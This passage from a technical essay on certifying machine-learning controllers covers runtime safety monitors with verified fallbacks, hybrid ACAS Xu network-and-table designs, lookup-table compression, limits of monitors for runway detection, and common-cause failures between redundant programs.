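to stop, so at that speed every state more than 6.25 metres from the wall is recoverable. But a monitor that waited until 6.25 metres would act too late. Suppose it checks twice a second and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates at 1 metre per second squared for the whole 0.8 seconds. The tractor then travels 4.32 metres, reaches 5.8 metres per second and needs a further 8.41 metres to stop. The monitor has to switch at 12.73 metres, about twice the plain stopping distance.

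A slower monitor or weaker brakes push this boundary further out. If the boundary is too far out, the fallback drives most of the time and the complex controller's advantage disappears.

Aviation has long used this idea. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a sophisticated flight controller alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the 747. The simpler controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the older design. In Auto GCAS, which pulls an aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground, a human pilot takes the place of the complex function, and the system contains no machine learning. The motorway study described earlier applied the idea to a network, and overriding the network's unsafe choices eliminated its crashes in simulation.

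Engineers don't always have a fallback that they can prove safe beforehand. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace that proof with checks during operation. The system lets a command through only if it has already found a safe plan to follow afterwards. If it can't find a new plan, it follows the last safe one. They used the method to keep groups of simulated F-16s apart, even though both the main controller and the fallback could be neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. The applicant then has to show that the checking program is correct, always finishes in time and has an accurate model of the aircraft.

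### Networks backed by the original tables

For ACAS Xu, engineers can find many of the networks' mistakes before flight. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a hybrid design that divides the inputs into boxes. For each box, a verifier checks that the network can only give advisories that the original tables also give there. Where the check fails, the system stores the table entries. In operation, a small program uses the table if the current input falls in a stored box, and the network otherwise.

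Unlike in an ordinary Simplex design, the program doesn't have to detect danger. It only checks a list that engineers compiled on the ground. Compiling the list is difficult because there are so many boxes to verify. There were 304,000 with both aircraft's speeds fixed and about 36 million with all five inputs. ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation by the Toulouse institute involved in the work, reports that a fast verifier confirmed 93% of the 36 million in three days. Reluplex would have taken more than a year.

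Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, simplified the task by checking points instead of boxes. They used two open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, one for turning and one for climbing or descending. They ran the networks on every point in the tables and stored each point where a network's answer was wrong.

| System | Points in the tables | Networks correct | Size of networks | Size of stored entries |
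|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB |
| Climbing or descending | 36 million | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the tables at every point. It rounds any input between points to the nearest point, so the networks receive only inputs that engineers have tested. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets EASA's demand for a bound on generalisation in the strongest possible way, because the networks never have to generalise. Even a poor network would pass, but it would need a longer list.

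But the rounding is coarse. The turning system has 41 values for the angle to the other aircraft, about 9 degrees apart, so the angle it uses can be off by up to about 4.5 degrees. The real systems are also much larger. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the full ACAS Xu has about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in their version.

At this point the network does little more than compress a table, and a decision diagram, a tree whose repeated parts are stored only once, can do that without introducing errors. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) stored the five horizontal ACAS Xu tables this way. Each table shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, with no change to any advisory.

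The original networks are smaller still, at about 0.5 megabytes per table. But when Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, the networks matched the tables on only 57% to 70% of the states that require a turn. They matched on at least 92% of the "clear of conflict" states, and an overall average would have hidden the difference. The diagrams were also faster than the networks, taking an average of 7 microseconds on one small processor board, compared with 514.

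So for this function, a close relative of the decision tree loses no accuracy, and the mixed design looks unnecessary. But the diagrams have two drawbacks. They amount to about 1.5 million lines of C code, which nobody will read, so the applicant has to rely on an exhaustive comparison with the tables. They also store only the chosen advisory, but the system needs the scores behind it when it has to avoid several aircraft at once.

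Both designs need a complete table of right answers, which exists for ACAS Xu but not for runway images. Pagetti (2022), presenting the earlier work, called ACAS Xu the simplest situation because it has such a "golden truth".

### Where a simple monitor fails

A tractor's monitor needs only distance and speed, which ordinary sensors can measure. A monitor for a runway detector would need the runway's location, which is what the detector is meant to find. If the monitor relies on the detector's output and the detector misses an obstacle, the monitor won't intervene.

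One common substitute is a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images. ANITI points out that even a perfect one would reject some images the network handles correctly and accept familiar images the network gets wrong. In ANITI's tests, the monitors designed to detect unfamiliar inputs were not always the best at preventing harm.

Independent information helps more. With a satellite position and a map of runways, the system could catch a detector error that puts the runway half a kilometre to one side. It couldn't catch errors smaller than those in the position and map, and if these were accurate enough to land by, the aircraft might not need the detector.

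The fallback can also be unsafe. A tractor can stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying. On the approach it can climb away only if it has enough fuel and there is no traffic above. An older design is not necessarily safe either. Boniol and colleagues found that the ACAS Xu tables violate several of the requirements that Katz and colleagues had proved for some of the networks. Either the requirements or the tables are wrong, and a design that falls back on the tables has the same problem.

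The main part and its backup can also fail together. Identical copies of a program share all its mistakes. *GURU* (2026) notes that this is the main common-cause concern, based on operating experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, and that the established defence is to use different designs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment testing how well this defence works. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification, and the researchers ran them on a million test inputs. The programs were individually quite reliable, but two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

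The likely reason is that some inputs are harder than others. Let p(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two separately written programs both fail with probability

average of p(x)² = (average of p(x))² + variance of p(x)

If the programs failed independently, the probability of joint failure would be only the first term. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on a tenth of those, and no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million, but they do so on one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

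This problem affects the two-network runway sign classifier, because fog is hard for both networks. An applicant therefore can't multiply the two failure rates to get the joint rate. A second design is still worth having, since one joint failure in 10,000 is ten times better than one failure in 1,000.

A proven monitor largely avoids this difficulty. If the monitor and the fallback keep the tractor safe whatever the complex controller does, it doesn't matter how often the controller fails or on which inputs. The tractor can still be unsafe if one of the proof's assumptions is false. For example, a dirty distance sensor can give both the controller and the monitor wrong readings, and wet ground can lengthen the stopping distance on which the boundary depends.

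### Choosing between the two routes

A tree and a bounded network require different evidence, and they fail in different places.

| | A readable tree does the whole job | A verified part bounds a complex model |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers must prove | Each leaf meets the requirements on its outputs | The fallback is safe from every recoverable state, and the switch always acts in time |
| What they must know | Which outputs are acceptable for which inputs | How the machine moves, and how accurate its sensors are |
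| What the training data affect | Safety and performance | Mainly performance, if the proof covers every command |
| Typical cost | Weaker performance on complicated tasks, abrupt commands | Extra parts, and interruptions when the monitor is cautious |
| Functions it suits | Cut-offs, warnings and advice based on a few meaningful readings | Driving, flying or charging within limits that sensors can measure |

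The tree is the better choice for a battery cut-off, because a monitor would need almost the same rules as the tree, so the network would add nothing. A bounded network makes more sense for a walking machine, where trees lost about half the score, as long as the machine can stop without falling over.

Engineers can also combine a network with a tree and verify the tree. A network could manage the charging current to make the battery last longer, while the repaired battery tree monitors the temperature and cuts the battery off above 80 °C. The tree no longer has to charge the battery well, so it can stay small enough to read, and a less accurate tree only causes some unnecessary cut-offs. This seems to be the most promising use of readable models in demanding functions.

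An authority might not give credit for it at the higher assurance levels. EASA does not lower a learned component's level just because it is part of a larger system, so the applicant would have to show that no command from the network can cause the hazard. That is feasible for the battery if the tree controls a separate switch. For a network that finds the runway during an automatic landing in fog, engineers have no tree that can do the job and no simple monitor that can detect when the network is wrong.
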